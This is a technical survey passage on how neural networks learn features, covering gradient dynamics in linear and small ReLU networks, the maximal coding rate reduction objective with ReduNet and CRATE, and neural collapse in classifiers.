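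In the 2013 paper, Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations on 32 items whose 1,000 features came from a branching tree. Linear networks with small random weights followed the predicted curves closely, even though their weights were not aligned at the start. Networks with tanh units, a smooth nonlinearity, did too, although Saxe and colleagues caution that this probably depends on the task.

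### Why small random weights line up

The exact solution assumes an aligned start, which random weights do not provide. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, explain why a small start can stand in for it. In a two-layer linear network with one output and whitened inputs, let β be the target direction and s its strength. While the weights are small, the output is almost zero and the equations reduce to

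da/dt = sWβ, dW/dt = s·aβᵀ,

where W is the first layer and a the second. The part of the weights that lines up with β soon outgrows the rest, as it did with free features in the first section. Alignment takes a time of order 1/s. The loss starts to fall much later, at a time of order (1/s)·ln(s/σ²), where σ is the scale of the starting weights. Shrinking σ delays the fall in the loss but leaves the alignment time unchanged, so the features can settle while the loss curve is still flat. In deeper linear networks the two times grow together as σ shrinks, though they can still be far apart.

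They observed this in a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. The neural tangent kernel aligned with the labels by about t = 50, and the loss began to change at about t = 300. After aligning, the kernel grew only in scale, so kernel regression with the final kernel predicted the trained network's outputs well, while regression with the initial kernel did not.

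With correlated inputs, the separation weakens. The kernel has to keep rotating while the loss falls, and regression with the final kernel no longer reproduces the network. The difficulty in the linear equations is that Σ_xx generally mixes the modes of Σ_yx. The autoencoder is an exception because its targets are its inputs, so the two matrices are equal and share their eigenvectors. From an aligned and balanced start, each direction with eigenvalue λ obeys τ du/dt = 2λu(1 − u), and the network learns the principal components in decreasing order of variance. The second assumption, that the two layers start with equal lengths, affects which features the network learns.

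### The same loss with different features

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solve the two-layer network for starts in which one layer is larger than the other. They assume whitened inputs, a hidden layer as wide as the smaller of the input and output, and starting weights that satisfy

W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI.

Gradient flow preserves the imbalance between the layers, which is measured here by λ (not a weight decay coefficient). If the weights are also aligned with the task, each mode follows a sigmoid as λ approaches zero. For very large positive or negative λ, all modes approach their targets at the same exponential rate, as in a one-layer network. These are the rich and lazy regimes from the first section.

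The final features follow from two conditions. In each mode, the strengths p₁ and p₂ of the two layers must satisfy p₁p₂ = s and p₂² − p₁² = λ, so

p₁² = √(s² + λ²/4) − λ/2.

For the two modes with s = 1.73 and s = 1, the first layer's squared strengths are 1.73 and 1 when λ = 0, which reflect the task. When λ = −20, they are 20.15 and 20.05, so the hidden features represent both modes almost equally and reflect little of the task, though the network's output is exactly the same. When λ = 20, they are 0.15 and 0.05. These features reflect the task, but they are so small that they contribute almost nothing to the neural tangent kernel.

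A network with small weights can therefore still be lazy if one layer is much larger than the other. An exactly balanced linear network ends with structured features even from large weights. In these solutions, the network is guaranteed to reach the global minimum whenever a certain matrix built from the starting weights and the task is invertible. The rule about imbalance does not directly apply to nonlinear networks, where a larger second layer can speed up feature learning.

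A much wider range of features is possible if the starting weights are unrestricted. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe all the weights that minimize the loss in a two-layer linear network. In one example, they choose weights that arrange the hidden vectors of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing any output. Among the minimum-loss solutions, those with the smallest total squared weights all have the same similarities between hidden vectors. Training from a small balanced start reaches this kind of solution.

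Braun and colleagues also found that a network must use structured features to be robust to noise in its weights. Robustness to noisy inputs and good generalisation do not require such features, since both depend only on the function the network computes. With equally many inputs and outputs, the expected increase in loss from small weight noise grows with ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖². For the two modes above, this sum is 5.5 at λ = 0 and 40.4 at λ = ±20.

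### How directions for concepts form

Researchers often look for a concept in a network as a direction in its features. A direction is most useful if it stays the same in different contexts, so that the vector from circle to square points the same way for red objects as for blue ones. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) defines abstraction as the cosine similarity between these two difference vectors and solves for how it changes during training.

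Their minimal model has two binary concepts, shape and colour, which define four classes. A class's mean feature vector is then a sum of a shape part, a colour part, a part for their interaction and a constant. The interaction part has one sign for red squares and blue circles and the other sign for the remaining two classes. If these parts are orthogonal, the two difference vectors share the shape part and have opposite interaction parts. Abstraction is therefore

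α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν),

where ν is the interaction's variance divided by the shape's. To solve for α, Yang and colleagues assume that inputs, targets and starting features all share this symmetric structure, and that the last layer is always optimal for the current features, with a penalty 1/γ on its weights. If q is the variance of one mode in the features, and x and y are its variances in the inputs and targets, then

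dq/dt = 2γxyq/(1 + γq)².

While q is small it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to xy. If the shape mode has the larger product, it outruns the interaction and α rises towards 1. Once q is large, its growth rate is proportional to xy/q, so q grows like √(xy·t) and the interaction catches up in part. The final value is

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y))/(1 + √(νₓν_y)).

Suppose the shape and interaction variances are equal in the inputs, so νₓ = 1, and the targets have ν_y = 0.25. Abstraction ends at 0.33, but if the starting scale is small enough, it first comes arbitrarily close to 1. The time it spends near 1 grows with the logarithm of one over the starting scale, so a researcher who stops training early could mistake near-perfect abstraction for the final state. With six hidden layers instead of one, abstraction in the last hidden layer would end at 0.53, closer to the targets' value of 0.6.

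As predicted, small convolutional networks trained on images of coloured shapes reached a lower maximum abstraction when their starting weights were larger, and deeper networks and later layers ended with more abstraction. These experiments support the direction of each effect but not the formulas' exact values.

For large pretrained models, they tested a different result. They prove that in infinitely wide two-layer networks, two common types of nonlinearity can only weaken abstraction between a unit's input and its output. To test this, they replaced the nonlinearity in one block with the identity and measured the features just after it. In DINOv3, a vision model, this raised or preserved the abstraction of shape in every layer. In Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model, it raised abstraction for all 18 bilingual concepts tested, such as the difference between an English word and its Spanish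 translation. Probes generalised at least as well for 17 of the 18, with an average gain of about one percentage point. These results are evidence about the effect of nonlinearities in trained models, but they don't show that abstraction followed the predicted path during training.

### A convergence proof with non-strict saddles

Adding even two ReLU units can remove the negative curvature that makes saddles easy to escape. Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, study the network

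f(x) = v₁ReLU(w₁·x) − v₂ReLU(w₂·x)

as it learns a linear target a·x from independent Gaussian inputs in d dimensions. Two units suffice because a·x = ReLU(a·x) − ReLU(−a·x). For positive v₁ and v₂, the expected loss is at its minimum when v₁w₁ = a and v₂w₂ = −a. It also has a continuum of non-strict saddles,

v₁w₁ = (c + 1)a, v₂w₂ = ca, with c > 0 or c < −1.

At these saddles both units point the same way. If c is positive, their difference is correct wherever a·x is positive, but both units output zero wherever a·x is negative, so the network outputs zero on half of all inputs. Tilting a unit slightly makes it respond to a thin wedge of that half. The wedge, the unit's response and the error there are all small, so the gain is only third order in the tilt.

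No theorem about strict saddles applies here, so Tinaz and colleagues follow the path of gradient descent, starting from small random weights and training both layers.

1. In the alignment phase, each step adds roughly μv₁a/2 to w₁, where μ is the step size, and the corresponding multiple of −a to w₂. The two vectors turn towards a and −a while still small.
2. In the growth phase, both layers get larger and keep their directions. This takes a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of √‖a‖ divided by the starting scale.
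3. In the refinement phase, the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the remaining loss, and the distance between the products vᵢwᵢ and their targets shrinks geometrically.

The proof requires n ≥ Cd training examples for some constant C, which is the best possible dependence on d. Gradient descent reuses the same examples at every step. The probability of failure falls exponentially with d.

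This guarantee depends on the signs of the output weights, which the theorem fixes at the start. In experiments with random signs, training got stuck only when both output weights had the same sign, which happens half the time. Such a network's outputs all have one sign, so it cannot fit a linear target. With four hidden units, a case the theorem does not cover, training got stuck less often, but individual units no longer lined up with a or −a. Only the sums of units with the same output sign did, so a test that checked single units for the predicted direction would fail even on a network that had learned the target perfectly.

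*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) proves convergence from almost every starting point for two ReLU units trained to imitate two others. A separate argument handles vanishing weights. The remaining saddles are strict, so a saddle-avoidance theorem completes the proof.

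## Maximal coding rate reduction: each class in its own subspace

A linear autoencoder finds one subspace for the whole dataset. For classification, it would be more useful to give each class its own subspace, at right angles to the others, because a classifier could then assign a new example to the closest subspace. *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* (Yu, Chan and colleagues, 2020) proposed maximal coding rate reduction, an objective whose optima have this structure. All of its local optima are now known for the case where the features are free variables, so we can see how much we learn from a complete landscape theorem about the features that training finds.

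### The objective

The coding rate estimates how much information per example it takes to record a set of features to within a precision ε. Put the d features of m examples into a matrix Z with d rows and m columns. The coding rate is

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/(mε²)) ZZᵀ).

The determinant measures volume. *ReduNet* (Chan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes the region that the features span as packed with small balls of radius ε. The more balls fit, the more information it takes to identify the ball a feature lies in.

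Let Z_k hold the features of the m_k examples in class k. The rate reduction is the coding rate of the whole set minus the average coding rate of the classes:

ΔR(Z) = R(Z) − Σ_k (m_k/2m) log det(I + (d/(m_kε²)) Z_kZ_kᵀ).

The first term rewards features that spread over many directions, and the second penalises spread within a class. Suppose there are two equally large classes, the precision is 0.5, and the feature vectors are two-dimensional with length 1. If both classes lie on the same axis, the two terms are equal and the rate reduction is 0. If each class has its own axis, the first term rises from 1.10 to 1.61 while the second stays at 1.10, so the rate reduction is 0.51 (using natural logarithms).

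Longer feature vectors always increase the rate reduction, so the objective needs a limit on length. Yu and colleagues either fix the total squared length of each class at m_k or place every feature vector on the unit sphere. Wang and colleagues, whose 2024 landscape theorem the first section mentioned, instead subtract a penalty:

F(Z) = ΔR(Z) − (λ/2)‖Z‖².

The penalty is easier to analyse than a constraint, but it allows features to shrink to zero.

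### All the local maximisers

Write α = d/(mε²) and α_k = d/(m_kε²). The theorem assumes that λ is positive and at most α(q − 1)/(q + 1), where q is the square root of m divided by the size of the largest class. Under this condition, Z is a local maximiser exactly when it meets three requirements:

- Features from different classes are orthogonal.
- Within each class, all nonzero singular values of Z_k equal the same number σ_k.
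- The rank r_k of each class is at most m_k, and the ranks add up to at most d.

The singular value has a closed form. With η_k = α_k − α − λ(m/m_k + 1),

σ_k² = (η_k + √(η_k² − 4λ²m/m_k)) / (2λα_k).

Every other critical point is a strict saddle, so gradient ascent from a random start avoids it with probability one. The singular values within a class are equal, so a test can compare only the subspaces and their scale with the theory. The theorem also does not determine which examples of a class end up close together.

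The proof starts from an inequality for determinants, which implies that

F(Z) ≤ Σ_k Σ_i f_k(σ_{k,i}), where f_k(σ) = ½ log(1 + ασ²) − (m_k/2m) log(1 + α_kσ²) − λσ²/2

and σ_{k,i} is the ith singular value of Z_k. The two sides are equal exactly when the classes are orthogonal. In that case, each singular value contributes separately, and the problem reduces to a function of one variable. The slope of f_k is zero at σ = 0 and at two positive values, whose squares solve a quadratic equation. Starting from zero, f_k first falls, then rises from the smaller positive value to the larger one, and then falls again. The condition on λ ensures that these two values exist even for the largest class.

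If every singular value is either zero or the larger value, no nearby point has a higher F, because the inequality also holds at nearby points and their singular values lie close to peaks of f_k. If some singular value equals the smaller value, it is at a local minimum of f_k, so changing it in either direction raises F and the point is a strict saddle. Wang and colleagues complete the proof by showing that F curves upwards in some direction at each of the remaining critical points, where classes overlap.

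### Total collapse is a local maximum

Wang and colleagues call this landscape benign, but in a weaker sense than in the first section, because its local maximisers need not be global. The theorem even allows all the ranks to be zero, in which case every feature vector is zero and the features carry no information about the input.

An expansion around Z = 0 confirms this. For a small matrix A, log det(I + A) is approximately the trace of A, so the first term of the rate reduction is about (α/2)‖Z‖². The term for class k is about (m_kα_k/2m)‖Z_k‖². Since m_kα_k = mα, this equals (α/2)‖Z_k‖², and the class terms also add up to (α/2)‖Z‖². They cancel the first term exactly, which leaves

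F(Z) ≈ −(λ/2)‖Z‖².

Total collapse is therefore a local maximum for every positive λ. The reward for separating classes starts at fourth order in the singular values σ. For orthogonal classes, it is about ¼α(α_k − α)σ⁴ per singular value, so a singular value grows only if σ² exceeds roughly λ/(α(α_k − α)).

One of Wang and colleagues' simulations has 100 features and classes of 30, 70, 40 and 60 examples, with λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5. These settings give α = 2 and a limit on λ of 0.51. The table lists the exact values for each class, in order of size. The threshold is the smaller positive value from the proof, below which a singular value shrinks to zero. The gain is the amount each dimension adds to the objective, which is f_k at the final singular value.

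| Class size | Threshold | Final singular value | Gain per dimension | Rank found by gradient ascent | Rank at the global optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.07 | 2.81 | 0.67 | 24 | 30 |
| 40 | 0.08 | 2.72 | 0.58 | 27 | 40 |
| 60 | 0.11 | 2.52 | 0.43 | 26 | 30 |
| 70 | 0.12 | 2.41 | 0.36 | 23 | 0 |

When the classes are orthogonal, a singular value of 0.06 in the class of 30 shrinks to zero, while one of 0.08 grows to 2.81. Overlap between classes makes growth harder, because growth in directions that other classes already occupy increases the first term less. Under gradient flow, singular values that all start below their thresholds therefore all shrink to zero, whether or not the classes are orthogonal.

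Random features with a standard deviation of 0.004 would almost always meet this condition, since the largest singular value for the class of 30 would be about 0.06. Wang and colleagues drew their starting features with a standard deviation of 1. The singular values for that class then range from about 4.5 to 15.5, far above the threshold, and their runs did not collapse. In linear networks, small initialisation favours structured features, but here a sufficiently small initialisation drives all features to zero. The strict-saddle theorem does not rule out this collapse because the origin is a maximum.

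### How the dimensions are divided among classes

The four classes in this simulation have 200 examples in total but share only 100 dimensions. A dimension adds more to the objective when it belongs to a smaller class, so the global optimum gives the classes of 30 and 40 examples all the dimensions they can use. The class of 60 gets the remaining 30 dimensions, and the largest class gets none, so all of its features are zero.

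Gradient ascent instead found ranks of 24, 27, 26 and 23. The measured singular values matched the formula, and features from different classes were orthogonal, as the theorem predicts for a local maximiser. The gains in the table give an objective of about 50.9 at this solution and 55.9 at the global optimum. Despite its lower objective, the solution found by gradient ascent is more useful for classification because it represents all four classes.

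Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that when classes have different sizes, local optima that divide the dimensions more fairly may be preferable. The problem is more severe when every class has more examples than there are features, as is usual in practice. If a dataset has 128 features and ten classes, nine with 5,000 images and one with 4,999, the global optimum gives all 128 dimensions to the smallest class and none to the other nine.

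Their suggestion is reasonable, but it undermines the objective as a measure of quality, because a better optimiser could find worse features. The theorem also allows any ranks within the limits, so it does not explain why gradient ascent divided the dimensions so evenly. The evidence for even divisions comes from simulations with one kind of random start. In another run, with eight classes and 100 features, a class of 20 examples received 17 dimensions while the two classes of 50 received 8 and 9. Gradient ascent again favoured small classes, but much less than the global optimum does.

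Even with equal class sizes, a global optimum can leave some classes with no dimensions. With four classes of 50 samples each, every dimension adds the same amount to the objective whichever class receives it. Gradient ascent found a global optimum with ranks of 25, 24, 24 and 27, but ranks of 50, 50, 0 and 0 would give exactly the same objective value.

The original length constraint rules out such solutions because it fixes each class's total squared length, so no class can vanish. Wang and colleagues prove that, for equal classes, the global optima of the constrained problem are also global optima of the penalised one if λ has the right value and ε is small enough. But for four classes of 50 examples and 100 features, the proposition as stated needs ε below about 10⁻²⁵, whereas the simulations use 0.5. The landscape theorem therefore gives little direct information about the constrained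 problem at practical settings.

Having more features than examples causes another problem. In a run with 300 features and 200 examples, each class received as many dimensions as it had examples. Because the singular values are equal, every example is then orthogonal to every other, including those in its own class. Two examples of the same class are no more alike than two of different classes, so comparing their feature vectors does not reveal the labels. The effect is already visible with 100 features. If 30 examples of equal length spread evenly over 24 dimensions, the typical cosine similarity between two of them is only about 0.09 in absolute value. Classifiers trained in the usual way tend towards the opposite extreme, where each class shrinks to a single point.

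### How fast ascent converges near a maximiser

The landscape theorem says nothing about speed. An objective can have a maximum so flat that gradient ascent slows to a crawl: near the top of −x⁴, for example, the gradient shrinks much faster than the distance to the top. In October 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Local Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction via Error Bounds*, ruled this out for the penalised objective. They prove that close to the set of local maximisers,

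distance to the set ≤ κ‖∇F(Z)‖

for some constant κ. The proof breaks the distance into three parts: extra singular values that should be zero, errors in the remaining singular values, and overlap between the class subspaces. It bounds each part by the gradient and then builds an exact maximiser close to the current point by making the subspaces orthogonal one at a time.

It follows that gradient ascent with a random start and a small enough constant step almost surely converges to a local maximiser, and that the gap between the objective and its limiting value eventually shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step (linear convergence). The result does not bound how long ascent takes to reach this phase. It also holds when ascent converges to total collapse, so fast convergence is not a sign of a good solution.

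The guaranteed factor is very close to 1. In the simulation with four unequal classes, κ must be at least 1/λ = 10, because the gradient near the origin is approximately −λZ. With that simulation's step size of 0.1, the guaranteed reduction in the gap is less than three parts in ten million per step. The theorem therefore explains why the gap eventually decays exponentially, but not how quickly it decays in practice. In the researchers' own simulations, with four classes of 200 examples and 64 to 256 features, both the objective gap and the distance to the last iterate decayed exponentially.

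For a real network, the proof needs a further condition, because the network's weights determine the features. A sufficient condition is that, near the maximiser, the neural tangent kernel for all features of all training examples has eigenvalues bounded away from zero. Small changes in the weights can then move the features in any direction. This requires at least as many weights as feature values, or 6.4 million for 50,000 images with 128 features each. Large networks have that many weights, but this does not guarantee that the eigenvalues are bounded away from zero, and Wang and colleagues present the condition as an extra assumption.

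The condition is also only local. In the first section's example, where h = w³, it holds near the optimum, but gradient flow from a negative w never reaches the optimum.

### Networks trained on the objective

No theorem shows that a network trained on this objective reaches these optima, but Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how close trained networks come. They used Adam to train multilayer ReLU networks on small, balanced subsets of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), then compared the final objective with the formula's value.

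For 1,000 MNIST digits in four classes, with 32 features, the formula gives a gain of 1.168 per dimension, or 37.38 in total. The trained network also reached 37.38. The two values also agreed to two decimals on the three larger MNIST subsets, which had up to 2,500 digits in ten classes. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in four classes, with 128 features, both values were 215.61.

The researchers also computed the largest cosine of a principal angle between any two class subspaces. It was at most 0.011 on MNIST, so the subspaces were at least 89.4° apart, and 0.004 on the four-class CIFAR-10 subset. Two random eight-dimensional subspaces of a 32-dimensional space would have a largest cosine of about 0.8, so the near-orthogonality is strong evidence that training found the predicted arrangement of classes on these examples.

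Matching the objective is weaker evidence than it appears. Because the classes were equally large, any division of the 32 dimensions among them gives 37.38, even one that erases three of the four classes, so the ranks need a separate check. The optimal value depends only on the sizes of the classes, not on which images belong to them. A network flexible enough to fit shuffled labels could therefore reach the same value on them. The match shows that training can fit these examples, but not that the network has learned anything the images of a class have in common.

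Chan and colleagues provide evidence on larger datasets. They trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional image network, to produce normalised 128-dimensional features on CIFAR-10. Features from different classes were nearly orthogonal, and those of each class spanned more than ten dimensions. Dividing the 128 dimensions equally among the ten classes would give each about 13. Assigning test images to the nearest class subspace gave 94.0% accuracy, compared with 93.9% for the same network trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.

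They then gave some of the training images random labels. With half of the labels corrupted, accuracy fell to 84.3% for rate reduction and 60.3% for cross-entropy. The coding rate of the whole set always converged to the same value, but the coding rates of the classes depended on how many labels were wrong. If the features could be chosen freely, randomly relabelling images would barely affect the optimum, since the classes would stay about the same size. The network therefore did not reach that optimum on the corrupted data. This was useful because the network compressed mainly the correctly labelled images.

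Wang, Liu and colleagues tracked training in three-layer networks with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Training went through a long initial phase, then a sharp transition after about 1,000 iterations on MNIST and 1,600 on CIFAR-10. The objective gap then decayed at a rate consistent with linear convergence. The runs used every training example at each step, as the theorem does, but the result for plain gradient ascent does not cover their adaptive optimiser and changing step size.

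### Optimal features that fail on new data

Because the objective depends only on features and labels, it cannot distinguish between two properties of an image that separate the training classes equally well. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, give an exact example with two binary inputs. One input always equals the label. The other differs from it with probability δ, which can change between training and testing. A network that maps the unreliable input to two orthogonal unit vectors falls short of the maximum rate reduction by

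½ log(1 + (a²/(1 + a)) δ(1 − δ)), where a = 2/ε².

With a precision of 0.5, the maximum is 0.51, as in the example at the start of this section. If δ is 0.001 during training, the shortfall is 0.0035, less than 1% of the maximum. If δ later rises to 0.999, the best classifier for the training data is wrong 99.9% of the time. When δ is zero during training, the unreliable input achieves the global optimum. Requiring the same features to be optimal in several training environments does not solve the problem, because the unreliable input can satisfy that requirement too.

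The researchers also trained a ResNet-18 with this objective on Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of waterbird training images have water backgrounds and 95% of landbird training images have land backgrounds. On test images with the opposite backgrounds, accuracy was 46.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and it was 10.9% for waterbirds on land. Maps of the network's sensitivity also highlighted the backgrounds, although the paper shows these maps for only one training image per class. A network can thus use a property that is useless on new data, in this case the background, to learn the class geometry that the theory predicts.

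### ReduNet: one layer per gradient step

Researchers have also used the objective to design networks. If each layer performs one step of gradient ascent on the features, a deep network should improve the objective layer by layer, and its weights should have a known purpose. Chan and colleagues built ReduNet on this principle. For a feature vector z, each layer computes

z + η(Ez − Σ_k (m_k/m) π_k(z) C_k z)

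and rescales the result to length 1. Here η is the step size, E = α(I + αZZᵀ)⁻¹ and C_k = α_k(I + α_kZ_kZ_kᵀ)⁻¹. The matrix E preserves directions that the features barely use and shrinks the others, so adding Ez pushes features into unused directions. The matrix C_k approximately picks out the part of z that lies outside the subspace of class k, and subtracting it moves z towards that subspace. Both matrices come directly from the training features at that layer, so building the network requires no backpropagation.

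The gradient depends on the class of each example, which is unknown for new inputs. ReduNet therefore estimates the probability π_k(z) of each class from the length of C_kz, which should be small for the correct class. *ESS-ReduNet* (2024) finds that when class subspaces are still poorly separated, these estimates are inaccurate and the layer moves features in the wrong direction.

In small experiments, the constructed layers worked as designed. With three clusters of points on a sphere, a 2,000-layer ReduNet steadily increased the rate reduction and made the clusters nearly orthogonal. In a network built from 100 MNIST digits, the rate reduction increased with depth on both the training digits and 100 new ones.

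These results are for a network whose weights are set by formula. To improve accuracy, Chan and colleagues built a 30-layer ReduNet from 500 digits, added a final linear layer and trained all the weights with cross-entropy on the full MNIST training set. Test accuracy rose from 89.8% to 97.8%. The same architecture trained from random weights reached 93.2%, so the constructed weights were a better starting point than random ones. But cross-entropy training changes the matrices E and C_k, so they no longer come from the gradient formula. The paper doesn't report the rate reduction at each layer after this training, so it is unclear whether the trained layers still increase the objective.

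### CRATE: does a trained transformer follow its design?

*White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) applies the same idea to transformers, networks that split an image into patches and represent each patch by a vector called a token. The resulting network, CRATE, aims to increase

R(Z) − R_c(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀,

where Z now contains the tokens of a single image and ‖Z‖₀ counts its nonzero entries. The term R_c adds up the coding rates of the tokens after projection onto several learned subspaces U₁, U₂ and so on, which do not correspond to classes. Each layer has an attention step, in which tokens exchange information, designed to lower R_c. A second step with ReLU units then makes the tokens sparser.

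Training sets the subspaces by backpropagation on a classification loss that does not include this objective. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction: Compression Is All There Is?* (2023) describes this as a separation between forward "optimization" and backward "learning". Training does not force the layers to keep optimising the objective, so whether they do has to be tested.

The original paper tested this on CRATE models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Both R_c and the share of nonzero entries, averaged over 1,000 images, fell from layer to layer in most cases. Untrained networks did not reduce these quantities effectively, and the decline became clearer with training. The paper concludes that the layers do what they were designed to do.

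*An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* (Hu, Zou and Xu, 2024) identifies an error in the derivation of the attention step. The error appears even with one token and one coordinate z. If R_c is ½ log(1 + z²), its gradient is z/(1 + z²), or approximately z − z³ for small z. A gradient descent step of size 1 moves z from 0.5 to 0.1, which lowers R_c. The attention step drops the first-order term z from the gradient and keeps only −z³. Subtracting −z³ moves z from 0.5 to 0.625, which raises R_c from 0.11 to 0.16.

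The original derivation contains a factor that plays the role of the missing term by shrinking the tokens before the attention output is added, but the implemented layer omits it. Hu and colleagues stacked 12 attention steps with random orthonormal subspaces and found that each step increased R_c, which it is meant to decrease.

They also measured complete CRATE layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They combined the three terms into one score, λ‖Z‖₀ + R_c − R, which should fall from layer to layer. In randomly initialised networks it fell almost steadily over the first nine of 12 layers and then rose. Hu and colleagues suggest that the ReLU step may compensate for the attention step. But as training proceeded, the score increased at nearly every layer, so the trained networks did worse on the objective than the untrained ones.

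The two papers therefore disagree about the effect of training, perhaps partly because they measured different quantities in different models. The original paper tracked two terms separately in larger models trained on ImageNet, while Hu and colleagues included the coding rate of all tokens and used smaller models and datasets. A decline in R_c across layers is also ambiguous. Each layer has its own subspaces, so R_c can fall because the subspaces changed, even if the tokens did not become more compact. The attention-only experiment avoids this problem by using the same subspaces to compare tokens before and after each step, but its weights are random. Making the same comparison in a trained network would test the design more directly.

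Hu and colleagues also trained versions of CRATE that follow the derivation to different degrees.

| Version | Attention step | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | As derived, with the error | 76.9% | 43.4% |
| CRATE-N | Sign reversed, so that it lowers R_c | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| CRATE-T | Output matrix transposed, with no basis in the derivation | 85.5% | 60.6% |
| CRATE | Output matrix learned freely | 86.7% | 62.4% |

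Correcting the sign helped, which gives the objective some support. But the two most accurate versions depart from the derivation, so compressing tokens as designed cannot be the main reason for CRATE's accuracy. CRATE also needs many more weights than ordinary vision transformers. Its largest version, with 78 million weights, reached 71.3% on ImageNet, while a standard transformer with 6 million reached 71.5%.

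The objective may still be useful as a diagnostic. Among CRATE models of the same width with different training settings, those with a lower average score tended to have a smaller gap between training and validation loss. The rank correlation was 0.45, the highest of the 23 measures that Hu and colleagues compared, but only slightly above the 0.42 for a simple measure of how confidently the network separates classes. Adding the score to the training loss improved accuracy for every version, but by only about 0.1 percentage points for CRATE itself.

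In *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) also interpret standard architectures, including ResNets and transformers, as optimisation algorithms that compress their input step by step. The measurements on CRATE do not directly test this broader claim. Hu and colleagues point out that their score is not properly defined for a standard transformer, because its attention step uses several independent matrices instead of one shared set of subspaces.

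## Neural collapse in classifiers

Training with cross-entropy tends to shrink each class's features towards a single point, whereas rate reduction gives each class a subspace. Papyan, Han and Donoho measured this shrinking in image classifiers and named it neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). They trained 480 convolutional networks of three standard designs on seven datasets, each with classes of equal size. For each of the 21 combinations of design and dataset, they analysed the network with the lowest test error. They continued training long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly, because cross-entropy stays positive and can keep falling. During this late phase, the features just before the last layer became steadily more regular.

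### Four properties and their measures

In a classifier with K classes, μ_c is the mean feature vector of class c, μ_G is the overall mean, and w_c is the last layer's weight vector for class c.

| Property | What happens | Measure, which falls to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class collapse (NC1) | The features of each class shrink to their mean | tr Σ_W / tr Σ_B |
| Simplex arrangement (NC2) | The centred class means μ_c − μ_G become equally long and equally spaced | Relative spread of the lengths, and the average of \|cos + 1/(K − 1)\| over pairs |
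| Self-duality (NC3) | The weight vectors line up with the centred class means | ‖W/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖‖ |
| Nearest-centre rule (NC4) | The network picks the class whose mean is closest | Share of inputs on which the two rules disagree |

Here Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their own class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around μ_G, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. The rows of W are the weight vectors, and the rows of M are the centred class means.

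With three classes, the centred means end up at the corners of an equilateral triangle, such as (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). The angle between any two is 120°, so their cosine is −½. If the features scatter around these corners with a variance of 0.01 in each coordinate, tr Σ_W is 0.02 and tr Σ_B is 1, so the first measure is 0.02. The weight vectors point at the same corners and divide the plane into three equal sectors.

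No arrangement can spread the classes further apart. If K unit vectors all have the same pairwise cosine c, their sum has squared length K + K(K − 1)c. That squared length cannot be negative, so c is at least −1/(K − 1). For ten classes the limit is −1/9, an angle of about 96°.

The nearest-centre rule follows from the other properties. If a feature h and a class mean m are both measured from μ_G, the squared distance between them is ‖h‖² − 2h·m + ‖m‖². If all the class means have the same length, the closest one has the largest h·m, and by self-duality its class also has the highest score.

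The simplex arrangement is weaker evidence of learning than within-class collapse or self-duality, because it is the only one of the three that random vectors nearly produce without training. Ten independent random vectors in 512 dimensions are nearly orthogonal and nearly equal in length, and subtracting the mean from orthogonal vectors of equal length turns them into a simplex. The cosines between the random vectors after centring therefore typically fall within about 0.04 of −1/9, the value for an exact simplex.

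### Why collapse is optimal when features are free

Treat the N feature vectors as free variables, collect them in a matrix H, and minimise the average cross-entropy plus the weight decay term (λ/2)(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²). Assume equal classes, no bias terms and at least K − 1 features. For an example of class y, define the margin m as its score for class y minus its average score for the other classes. If w̄ is the average weight vector,

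m = (K/(K − 1)) (w_y − w̄)·h.

Three inequalities then determine the optimum:

1. For a given margin, the cross-entropy is at least log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)), with equality when all the wrong classes get the same score.
2. This bound is a convex function of m. For a given average margin, its average is therefore lowest when every example has the same margin.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average margin is at most a constant times ‖W‖‖H‖. Equality requires w̄ = 0 and every feature vector to be the same multiple of its class's weight vector.

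For given ‖W‖ and ‖H‖, the loss is lowest when all three inequalities are equalities. The third equality gives within-class collapse and self-duality. Equal margins then make the weight vectors equally long, and equal scores for the wrong classes make the cosine between any two weight vectors −1/(K − 1). Weight decay only sets the scale, and the best scale is zero if λ is very large.

*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* proves that these are the only global minimisers and that every other critical point is a strict saddle. When there are more features than classes, the negative curvature comes from a feature direction that the network does not use. Let G be the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the scores Z = WH. At a critical point, WᵀW = HHᵀ. If no singular value of G exceeds λ, the point satisfies the optimality condition of a convex problem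 in Z (cross-entropy plus λ times the sum of Z's singular values), so it is a global minimum. Otherwise there are unit vectors u and v with uᵀGv > λ. Since W has more columns than rows, some unit vector a satisfies Wa = 0, and therefore also aᵀH = 0. Replacing W by W + t·uaᵀ and H by H − t·avᵀ changes the scores by −t²uvᵀ. For small t, the cross-entropy falls by about t²·uᵀGv, which is more than the λt² rise in the penalty, so the point is a strict saddle.

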